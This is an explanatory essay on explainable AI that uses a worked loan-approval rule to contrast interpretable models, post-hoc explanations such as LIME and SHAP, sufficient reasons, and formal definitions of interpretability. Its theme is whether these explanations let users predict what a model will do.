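# Whether Explanations Let People Predict a Model: Formal Interpretability and Explanation for Users

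## Interpretable models, explanations and predicting what a model will do

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that engineers fit to past data instead of writing by hand. It takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a decision. Many models contain millions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell from the numbers why a given input led to a given output. Some researchers therefore build models that a person can read, such as a short list of rules. Others leave the model as it is and develop separate methods to explain its behaviour after training.

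A system's rule and its reasons for a decision are both often called explanations for users, but seeing them may not help a user predict what the system will do next. An applicant who has read why a bank rejected her should be better able to say what it would have decided if she had no debt, but this can't be assumed. In *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, Zhong (2026) treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question that simply displaying information about a model does not settle.

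### A loan model small enough to read

Suppose a bank uses one rule to decide on loans. It approves applicants who have a high income and either no debt or a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). The model is H ∧ (N ∨ G), where H stands for high income, N for no debt, G for a guarantor, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". Since each of the three facts can be true or false, there are eight kinds of applicant.

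| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | No | Approve |
| High | No | Yes | Approve |
| High | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| High | Yes | No | Reject |
| Not high | Either | Either | Reject (four kinds of applicant) |

This is an interpretable model, which means that a person can read its form directly, here one short rule. Small decision trees and linear formulas with few terms are other common examples. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes such models as constrained in form, and adds that no single definition can serve every field because the useful constraint varies. She gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that the US justice system uses to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but she reports that a three-rule model using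 only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

Suppose that the bank keeps its rule secret, or that the rule is somewhere in a neural network where nobody can find it. An analyst can still submit applications, record the decisions and fit a simpler rule to them. The result is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The analyst's rule might be "approve if income is high", which matches the bank's decision for seven of the eight kinds of applicant but fails for the one high-income kind that the bank rejects. Rudin's objection to post-hoc methods starts from such mismatches. If an explanation is wrong about the model's decision in 10% of cases and readers cannot tell which ones, they have little reason to trust it in any particular case.

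Other post-hoc methods explain one decision at a time. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many variants of an input by removing parts of it, runs the model on each variant, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a linear formula with a few terms to the results. The formula only has to approximate the model near that input. They tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. The words with large weights in the formula included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", none of which relates to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

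LIME's output is a feature attribution: a score for each part of the input, meant to give that part's contribution to the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce a formula of the same shape,

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M,

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is that feature's score, and φ₀ is a starting value. Their own method, SHAP, starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the average. Because the order makes a difference, SHAP takes the mean over all possible orders.

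The loan model is small enough to do this by hand. The bank approves an applicant with a high income, no debt and no guarantor (output 1). If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 0.375. Learning that her income is high raises the average to 0.75. Learning next that she has no debt raises it to 1, and the missing guarantor then changes nothing. If the missing guarantor comes first, the average drops from 0.375 to 0.25. Averaged over all six orders, the high income contributes about +0.42, the absence of debt +0.29 and the absence of a guarantor −0.08. Before rounding, these contributions and the starting average add up to 1, the model's output.

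Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. An explanation can match every output without being faithful. If everyone in the bank's records with a high income lived north of the river, and nobody else did, the rule "approve if the applicant lives north of the river and has either no debt or a guarantor" would reproduce every decision on file, even though the model never uses addresses. Moving north of the river would not help an applicant get approved. Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica accused of depending on race after fitting a linear model that included race to its outputs. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses those without using race.

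Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful doesn't help, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. They also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, because an approximation loses information, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. They want this even for models that their designers present as interpretable. Attention weights, which set how much a neural network draws on each word, were once considered interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this.

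### Asking the reader what comes next

Two questions about the loan model show how to test a reader.

Forward simulation means predicting a model's output on a new input. For example, given an applicant with a high income, a debt and a guarantor, a person would try to predict the model's output, which is "approve".

Counterfactual simulation means predicting a model's output on a changed input after seeing its output on the original. For example, suppose a person sees that the bank's model approved an applicant with a high income, no debt and no guarantor. The person then predicts what the model would return if the same applicant had a debt, and the correct answer is "reject".

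The bank's rule gives a reader enough information to answer both questions. A reader who has only the analyst's version, "approve if income is high", gets the forward question right and the counterfactual one wrong. A reader who has only the SHAP scores for the approved applicant might naturally subtract the 0.29 for the absence of debt, get 0.71 and predict approval, but the model rejects. The scores are correct, but they record how averages changed as one applicant's details were added, and they don't reliably show what happens when one of those details changes. Only an experiment can show how often real readers make this subtraction.

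Both tests go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In their counterfactual task, participants see an input, the output and an explanation, and have to say what must change to get a different output. For the rejected applicant with a high income, the right answers are to clear the debt or find a guarantor. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the task by showing participants an edited input and asking for the new output, because this scales better than collecting people's own edits. Their version is also easier to score, but participants can guess right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question. A correct answer also does not show that they could have found the useful change themselves, which is what a rejected applicant mostly wants to know. "Counterfactual simulation" below always means the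 Hase and Bansal version.

### What transparency can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term. He divided transparency, one part of interpretability, into three kinds.

The strictest sense is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. The loan model meets this standard easily. Size matters more than type, so a rule list with hundreds of entries fails, and Lipton allows that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree. A tree's size can be measured by the whole tree or by the path a single input takes through it. One applicant's path may take ten steps through a tree with thousands of branches, so a person can trace any one decision without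 understanding the whole tree.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The loan model is decomposable as long as "high income" means something like "above 40,000 a year". If the bank replaced income with a score from another program, the rule would be just as short and a clerk could still apply it, but its first condition would mean nothing to her. Lipton warns that intuitive meanings can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

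Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep learning. The loan rule alone isn't enough to tell whether it has algorithmic transparency, because that depends on how the bank arrived at it. This sense of transparency has the least to do with whether users can predict a model. A linear formula with ten thousand terms can have algorithmic transparency even though no customer could use it to predict a decision.

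Hase and Bansal use "simulatable" more loosely than Lipton does. They call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs by any means, so they can test people who have only explanations of the model and never see the model itself. This looser sense is more useful for comparing a rule with a set of feature scores, so simulatability below means the degree to which a person can work out or predict a model's outputs.

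### Evaluation with people and without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. For the loan model, the bank's officers might handle appeals with and without an explanation, while researchers count how many wrong decisions the officers catch. They add that such a study needs to compare the results with how much an explanation written by a person would have helped. Application-grounded evaluations provide the most direct evidence available, but they are slow and expensive.

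Human-grounded evaluation still involves people but gives them a simpler task. Participants can be members of the public, which allows larger samples at lower cost. The forward and counterfactual questions belong at this level. So does asking people which of two explanations is better, although that measures which explanation they prefer, not whether they can predict the model.

In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule or the depth of a tree, without human subjects. The loan rule, with three conditions, would score very well.

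The number of conditions in a rule is evidence about its readers only if experiments have already shown that fewer conditions help them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of functionally grounded work assume that such experiments have been done. They found that researchers often skipped this step, declaring a class of models interpretable and then optimising within it, on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They recommend matching the claim to the evaluation. A bank that shows its new rule is shorter than the old one can claim only that. If members of the public can predict the rule's decisions, that is good evidence about prediction, but it doesn't show whether loan officers will catch more errors.

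### How authors use the words

Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read, and uses "explainable" for black boxes with a second model attached. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did and what the output means to the user. A model with a readable mechanism is therefore interpretable in Rudin's sense but, if NIST's definitions are taken literally, explainable in NIST's. In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) relates interpretability to a model's structure, and explainability to its connection with what a field already knows. By those definitions, the loan rule is already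 interpretable, and becomes explainable once someone connects it with what lenders know about debt. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably, and Hase and Bansal don't distinguish them either.

Authors disagree on whether interpretability implies explainability or the reverse. Zhong found that some consider a transparent model explainable by default, others consider an explainable model interpretable by default but not the reverse, and a third group treats the words as synonyms. Practitioners are also split, with 7 of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) considering the terms interchangeable. *Position* (2026), a call for firmer foundations, names the lack of definitions as the field's main open challenge. The 34 responses to its survey mentioned 40 distinct methods in 6 classes of explanation.

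ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses "explainability" throughout as an umbrella term for a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Because this definition includes an audience, nobody can establish a claim of explainability by inspecting the model alone.

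From here on, "interpretable" describes only the form of a model, not whether any reader has understood it. A formal artefact is any output with a mathematically defined relation to the model. Examples are the loan rule, a decision tree, a set of weights and a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. An explanation for people is information that gives a particular audience a correct understanding of the model. The evidence for that understanding is what those people can then do, such as answer the two loan questions. Keeping these terms separate avoids settling a disagreement among researchers by definition. Some hold that a formal artefact already is an explanation for people. Others include the user in the mathematical definition of interpretability, as in inference equivariance, which requires that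 the user's own inference always give the model's result.

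## What a formal interpretability result guarantees

A proof about an explanation can be correct and still leave a user unable to predict the model, because most such proofs concern only the model and the explanation as a formal object. The first step in judging a claim is therefore to check what was proved, whether it covers a single decision or the whole model, which inputs it applies to, and what it assumes about the user.

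### A reason that guarantees one decision

Let f be the model, x one applicant's details and S a set of her features. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

1. f(y) = f(x) for every applicant y who has the same values as x on the features in S, and
2. no smaller set contained in S meets condition 1.

In words, the facts in S settle the decision whatever the other facts are, and every fact in S is needed to do so. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give the same definition in logic. They write the model as a formula. A combination of facts that makes the formula true is an implicant, and it is a prime implicant if removing any fact would stop it from being one. A sufficient reason for an approval is a prime implicant that the applicant satisfies. For a refusal, they use the negation of the formula. Earlier work called a sufficient reason a "PI-explanation",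 and Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls it an "abductive explanation".

The bank approves applicants who have a high income and either no debt or a guarantor, so it approves an applicant who has all three. {High income, no debt} is a sufficient reason for this decision, because the bank approves everyone who has both, with or without a guarantor. Neither fact is enough alone, because the bank rejects some high earners and some people without debts. By the same check, {high income, guarantor} is also a sufficient reason. {No debt, guarantor} is not, because the bank rejects low earners who have both.

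Many popular methods don't offer this guarantee. Marques-Silva complains that explanations without formal guarantees can be consistent with opposite predictions, such as one that fitted both an approved and a declined bank loan. In this example, "high income" on its own is also consistent with both outcomes.

Now suppose the bank gives the applicant only {high income, no debt}, and she wonders what would happen if she took on a debt. She may well predict a refusal, but the bank would still approve her because she has a guarantor, which the reason leaves out. Nothing in the reason was false, but condition 2 is easy to misread. It means that deleting "no debt" from the *reason* destroys the guarantee, not that changing this fact about the *applicant* changes the decision.

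She could make this mistake even if she reasoned carefully. Suppose she knows that the bank uses only these three facts, but doesn't know its rule. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, because each of the eight kinds of applicant can be either approved or refused. The table shows how many rules fit what she has learned, and how many of those would approve her with a debt.

| What she knows | Rules that fit | Rules that approve her with a debt |
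|---|---|---|
| The bank approved her | 128 | 64 |
| Also, {high income, no debt} is a sufficient reason | 36 | 12 |
| Also, {high income, guarantor} is the only other one | 8 | 8 |
| The bank's whole rule | 1 | 1 |

Condition 1 fixes two approvals. Condition 2 requires at least one refusal among the two kinds of high earner with a debt, and at least one among the two kinds of low earner without a debt, which leaves 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 rules. If she treats these rules as equally likely, a provably correct reason lowers the probability she gives to the right answer from a half to a third. Without condition 2, 64 rules would fit and half of them would approve her, so the drop comes from the minimality of the reason. Real applicants know other things about banks, so these fractions don't forecast how they would answer.

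Darwiche and Hirth's tools can answer her question properly. The complete reason for a decision joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". A fact is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and they prove that changing exactly one necessary fact always changes the decision. For this applicant, only the high income is necessary. Under their definitions, the bank could not say it approved her "because" she has a high income and no debt, since they reserve "because" on its own for decisions with exactly one sufficient reason. The bank could say it "would approve you even if you had a debt, because you have a high income and a guarantor", which is the fact she was missing.

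Marques-Silva also covers contrastive explanations, which answer "why not?" questions. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values would have to change to get a different decision. The applicant has two such sets, one with only her income and the other with her debt and guarantor. From these she could work out that a debt alone would not change the decision.

An algorithm can find one sufficient reason by starting with all the facts in the application and trying to drop them one at a time. It leaves a fact out whenever a logic solver confirms that the remaining facts still settle the decision. If the algorithm tries to drop the debt status first, it ends with {high income, guarantor}, but if it tries the guarantor first, it ends with {high income, no debt}. The order a programmer happened to choose can therefore determine which reason an applicant receives, and so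 which mistake she is likely to make. Listing every reason isn't always practical, because some decisions have too many.

Finding a single reason is often feasible. Marques-Silva reports fast methods for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and several other model families. Random forests, which take a vote among many trees, are harder in theory. Even deciding whether some input leads to a given output is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. But he reports that in practice, solvers produced formal explanations for random forests more efficiently than heuristic methods produced informal ones.

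Publishing an interpretable model doesn't remove the need for this work. Marques-Silva cites evidence that even decision trees can give arbitrarily redundant explanations. The bank could write its rule as a tree that tests for a guarantor first, then for debt if there is no guarantor, and for income last. The path that approves an applicant with no guarantor, no debt and a high income would include all three conditions, although {high income, no debt} is sufficient. A reader could easily conclude that lacking a guarantor had helped the applicant.

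The guarantee also depends on which inputs "every applicant" includes. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, consider features that can't occur in every combination. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" can be shortened to "drug A". They prove that taking such constraints into account never makes reasons longer and sometimes makes them shorter. If the bank accepts guarantors only for high earners, {guarantor} becomes a sufficient reason by itself. This guarantee holds only while the constraint does, so it fails once a branch lets a low earner name a guarantor.

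### Matching the model in the user's own terms

The definition of a sufficient reason does not mention a user. Pietro Barbiero, of IBM Research, and several groups of co-authors have tried to include one. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) propose a test modeled on Turing's, in which a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs. They imagine Donald Duck with a thermostat whose manual he has lost. He is sweating with the wheel at position 6. He guesses that higher positions mean more heat, turns the wheel down to 4, and correctly predicts that he will be comfortable. He does not know how the electronics work, but he can translate wheel positions into heat, a term he can reason with.

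Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into a definition. Let m be the model, h a function that represents the user's own inference, and τ a translation from the machine's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable for that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

This property is called inference equivariance. For example, suppose the bank's computer stores each applicant as three digits. The first is 1 if the applicant has a high income, the second is 1 if they have no debt, and the third is 1 if they have a guarantor. The computer returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A clerk wants to predict the result for the file (1, 0, 1).

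| | Input | | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's terms | (1, 0, 1) | → m → | 1 |
| Translation | ↓ τ | | ↓ τ |
| Clerk's terms | High income, a debt, a guarantor | → h → | Approve |

Two routes lead from the top left of the diagram to the bottom right. One runs the model and then translates its output, and the other translates the file and then has the clerk work out the answer. Mathematicians say such a diagram commutes when both routes always give the same result. Both give "approve" for this file, and the model is interpretable for the clerk if they also agree for the other seven.

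If the clerk instead follows the analyst's rule, "approve if income is high", the routes disagree for one file. Barbiero and colleagues would call the model partially interpretable for the clerk, since they treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They also point out that a post-hoc explanation adds a second diagram, because the simpler model has to match the original and the user has to match the simpler model.

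### The cost of checking every input

A clerk could check all eight files in a few minutes, but with D yes-or-no features there are 2ᴰ possible inputs. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has D = 100, so there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible pictures. Checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. (The number of pictures is below the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, not above it as Barbiero and colleagues write in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, but they are right that there are too many to check.) Checking only the training examples isn't enough, because agreement on those doesn't guarantee agreement on new inputs.

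Their solution is to compress the input into a small number of concepts that the model and the user share. Call the input X, the output Y and the concepts C. The compression works if X adds nothing to what C already reveals about Y, or in symbols

I(Y; X | C) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the bank's program reads 100 yes-or-no boxes on a form, but the boxes affect the decision only through income, debt and guarantor. Every form with the same three concepts then gets the same decision, so eight checks do the work of 2¹⁰⁰.

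The general theorem is that inference equivariance can be verified in fewer than exponentially many steps in D if and only if such a compression exists, with fewer concepts than features, and the translation of every concept and of the output is sound. A translation is sound if the user's word applies to the same objects as the machine's term. Most of the proof is counting, since K yes-or-no concepts give at most 2ᴷ combinations to check.

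I think this saves less work than it seems to, because the eight checks cover only the step from concepts to decision. Suppose the program sometimes marks a form as "high income" when a clerk would not. The clerk could pass all eight checks and still mispredict real applications. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the translation is sound, but someone still has to show that it is. In practice, researchers usually train the model's concepts to match a reference set, so the model can still mislabel new forms.

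The exponential count also assumes that the checker treats both functions as tables. When both are written as formulas, a solver can often compare them without listing any inputs, and Marques-Silva notes that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. A solver can't do this for a real clerk, because nobody has a formula for how he decides. An examiner can only ask him about cases and, with more than a handful of concepts, only about a sample of those cases.

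### The conditions added in 2026

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) keeps inference equivariance and adds three conditions. It calls all four "symmetries", meaning properties that remain unchanged under a particular transformation.

Information invariance restates the compression requirement that the model should keep the information that matters for the output and discard the rest. Feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP don't qualify under this standard because they score the original inputs and don't guarantee any smaller set of variables to check.

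Concept-closure invariance requires translations to be sound. The loan model shows why matching outputs can't replace this requirement. Suppose the clerk swaps the labels of two digits, reading "no debt" as "guarantor" and vice versa. The bank's rule treats these two facts alike, so he still predicts all eight decisions correctly. But he would describe an applicant with a debt and a guarantor as debt-free with no guarantor. If she lost her guarantor, he would change the wrong digit in her file. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes a related failure, called a reasoning shortcut, in which the diagram commutes although the model's concepts mean the opposite of what their labels suggest.

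Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't match it, because no choice of weights gives a high score to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a low score to both (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can match it. That term equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a large negative weight on it lowers only the score for (1, 1). The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

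They conclude that a user's ability to predict outputs is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability, since it doesn't show that the user understands the model's internal behaviour. For example, a second clerk at the bank gives two points for a high income, one for no debt and one for a guarantor, and predicts approval at three points or more. He is right about all eight kinds of applicant. Then a new kind of applicant arrives, a low earner with no debt and two guarantors. The clerk counts three points and predicts approval, but the bank rejects her because it requires a high income, which his method doesn't.

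### The bounded formal user

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, specify the user more fully. Their "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary, a way of assigning values to its words, and limited time or computing power. Such a user might judge an object to be round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and multiply these to get 0.27 for "small and round". A model is interpretable for this user on three premises:

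- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
- The output depends only on the shared concepts, so changing the background of a picture can't change the answer unless it changes a concept.
- The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions could be perfectly well defined, but nobody could use it.

Each premise becomes a mathematical constraint, which a developer can either add to the training objective or build into the model's architecture. Constraints built into the architecture held for every input, while those added to the training objective held only approximately, and only on data like the training data.

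The premise about limited computing power is much weaker in the experiments. The authors trained several small language models with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They count the premise as satisfied because the step from concepts to tokens is linear. But predicting the next token by hand could take up to 623 terms for each of 2,000 scores, or more than a million weights in all. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* puts the human limit at about seven variables at a time, give or take two. The mathematical constraint guarantees the form of the calculation but not its size, so matching the premise would require a separate limit on size.

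A similar gap affects the paper's main finding, that a model can be fully interpretable without losing accuracy. The language model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Barbiero and colleagues removed most of this difference by adding a "residual", a component that uses information outside the concepts. They kept the residual from interfering with how the concept-based part learned, but when it is switched on, two inputs with identical concepts can get different outputs. A user who knew every concept could therefore predict the output of the concept-based part, but not necessarily that of the complete model.

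They also studied Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 concepts that its developers had defined with human supervision. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which the authors concede is still too many for a person to inspect easily. Cutting the number to 16 made the dependence exact but worsened the model's predictions.

### From a possible user to an actual one

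The definition of inference equivariance changed between 2025 and 2026. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, the function h represents the user, and the model has to match h. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* requires that a matching function *exist* in the user's "hypothesis space", the set of mental models available to that user. The paper takes the properties of this set as given.

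These are two different statements:

- Some function h that the user could hold matches the model.
- The people who use the model actually compute h.

Assumptions about the user are enough to prove that a matching function exists, but showing that actual people can predict the model requires evidence from them. Suppose a new bank clerk can follow any rule about three yes-or-no facts. His hypothesis space contains all 256 possible rules, including the bank's. A matching function therefore exists before anyone has told him anything about the bank, but he would still be guessing on his first day. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* comes close to this point when it notes that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable h.

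The 2026 paper nevertheless concludes that if a model is compatible with a user's hypothesis space, "that user can predict the model's results". This follows only if the user has also identified the right function in that space, remembers it and applies it without mistakes. An explanation is supposed to help the user identify the function, but the model would be just as compatible with the user's hypothesis space if the user received a bad explanation or none at all.

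*The Standard Interpretable Model* argues that once someone has fixed the premises, whether a model satisfies them is a formal question that needs no user study. It treats the claim that a human can correctly predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs as a separate one, which user studies could prove false. That seems right, and it means that a developer who cites the paper's constraints has evidence only for the formal claim.

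None of the four papers by Barbiero and his co-authors reports a study of whether explanations let people predict a model. The first three offer definitions, arguments and invented users such as Donald Duck, the student and the researcher. *The Standard Interpretable Model* reports experiments, but on language models and image models rather than people. The work on sufficient reasons also lacks such a study. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate their definitions with a case study of a classifier. Gorji and Rubin compare the reasons they obtain with and without constraints, on synthetic classifiers and on ones learned from real data. They measured how short the reasons were, but not whether people who read them could predict the next decision.

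## Whether the output of an interpretable model is an explanation for its users

None of these proofs involves a reader, yet researchers often present a readable rule or a proved reason as an explanation for whoever uses the model. Set out in steps, the argument that would justify this is:

1. The artefact is the model itself, or is exactly true of it.
2. To state what determined an output is to explain that output.
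3. So anyone who receives the artefact has an explanation of the output.

Suppose the bank emails its rule, H ∧ (N ∨ G), to an applicant it has just refused. The rule is the model, and together with her details it determines the decision, so step 1 holds and the email states what determined the output. If she can't read logical symbols, step 3 is true only in the sense that she has received an explanation. She still doesn't know why the bank refused her. To conclude that she does, we need to add the premise that the recipient can work out from the artefact what determined the output. This reader premise is about a person, while steps 1 and 2 mention only the artefact, the model and the output.

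### Faithful by construction

The case for step 1 comes from Rudin, who writes that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations" and that these are faithful to what the model computes. She argues that if a separate explanation matched a black box everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and she would prefer to call it a summary of the model's predictions. Her argument applies to explanations that stand in for a whole model. A sufficient reason is separate from the model but still exactly true, because it covers only inputs that share certain facts.

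Faithfulness is useful even to someone who never tries to predict anything. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error, since each has over 130 factors. By the same arithmetic, a loan form with three entries would contain an error about 3% of the time, and an applicant who had seen the rule would know which three entries to check. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. She says a judge could see it directly with a transparent model, which assumes that a judge who reads a list of factors will notice which one is missing.

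Readers also enter through the definition of an interpretable model. Rudin describes such a model as one whose form is constrained so that it is "useful to someone" or obeys knowledge of its field, for example that the output must rise with a certain variable. Because of the "or", a model can qualify without being useful to any reader. A later definition, which Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, base on hers, requires constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data "more easily understood by humans". In their scheme, a developer trains the model to minimise

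average error on the training data + C × interpretability penalty,

where C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a lower penalty. If the penalty is the number of leaves in a decision tree, a larger C will favour trees with fewer leaves. This doesn't show that people understand the tree. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting models would not necessarily be interpretable enough to use, and that settling on a definition may take several rounds of work with experts in the field. They leave questions of human-computer interaction for "another day".

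A developer therefore has to choose between two meanings of "interpretable". If the word describes only a model's form, the developer can establish step 1 by inspecting the model but learns nothing about readers. If it means that people understand the model more easily, a conclusion about readers follows directly, but the developer needs evidence about people before calling the model interpretable.

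### Whether a true account of the cause explains

Philosophers of science have debated step 2 for decades. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply four accounts of explanation from this debate to neural networks. Under the oldest, which Hempel and Oppenheim proposed in 1948, explaining an event means deducing it from a set of facts and at least one law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a flat table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals (a law) and someone has brought a magnet close (a fact). The loan decision fits this pattern if the bank's rule counts as the law, since the refusal follows from that rule and the facts that the applicant has a high income, a debt and no guarantor.

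Erasmus and colleagues then argue that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being one. If someone replaces one law with a hundred that jointly imply it, the deduction becomes harder to follow but remains valid. Their main example is an 18-layer neural network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. All its weights and the numbers that encode one image are enough to deduce the grade the network gives that image. By their standard, this information explains the grade, although most users would find it extremely hard to understand.

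In their account, understanding requires an explanation plus a further condition that depends on the person, so an explanation can exist before anyone understands it. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better, for instance by explaining only one patient's result or by approximating the network with a small tree.

This view supports step 2, but it doesn't help Rudin much. If a full list of weights explains what a neural network does, then a black box comes with an explanation just as the three-condition loan rule does. The rule is better only if people can follow it more easily. Erasmus and colleagues also reject step 3 if "has an explanation" means "understands", because they hold that people can explain things they don't understand.

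An objection to step 2 comes from the redundancy already seen in decision trees, where a path can include conditions that made no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, find the same problem in lists of rules, which a reader works through from the top until one applies. The short model that Rudin compares with COMPAS is such a list, and the version she prints also uses sex:

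- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a woman of 40 with five prior offences, the first two rules fail and the third applies. Anyone with five prior offences would get the same prediction, whatever their age or sex, but someone who retraces the steps may well say that her age and sex played a part. For a man of 30 with two prior offences, all three rules fail and the last line, which has no conditions, applies. To find out what determined his prediction, a reader has to go back over the failed rules and see that his age excludes him from the first two and his record from the third. The list is the model and contains everything needed, but the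 reader still has to work out what determined the prediction.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that a program should compute the minimal reason and give it to people. This assumes that a human decision-maker needs the smallest sufficient set of facts. But a minimal reason could make the loan applicant with a guarantor less likely to predict correctly how a debt would affect the decision. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how many unnecessary facts the models' own rules and paths contained, but did not test whether removing them helped anyone.

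A true account of how a model reached its output can also fail to answer the user's question. Many early expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules, explained a decision by putting the rules they had applied into words. These explanations came straight from the program, so they satisfied step 1. But *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that they proved inadequate and that developers began to add justifications, or arguments for why the system had made a particular decision. Similarly, the loan applicant might understand the bank's rule perfectly and still want to know why having a guarantor is as good as having no debt.

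*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a NIST report, describes a model of the risks facing pneumonia patients. Researchers built it as a sum of separate curves so that doctors could inspect the effect of each feature. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma because it was trained on data from a hospital that usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A reader who didn't know this could correctly understand how the model treats asthma, yet wrongly conclude that asthma protects patients. That mistake wouldn't stop the reader from predicting the model's output, but a patient could die if a doctor relied on the model to decide whom to send home.

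### What the reader has to supply

Mueller and colleagues hold that whether a text or diagram is an explanation depends on how it interacts with the learner's knowledge, beliefs and goals, and with the situation. The bank's rule could therefore be an explanation for a loan officer but not for an applicant. Computer scientists, they note, often call a system interpretable when its outputs can be formally shown to be correct or optimal. They regard such a demonstration as a justification that "does not necessarily work" for other people. They don't claim that formal accounts help only computer scientists, and they cite evidence that users like explanations in somewhat formal terms.

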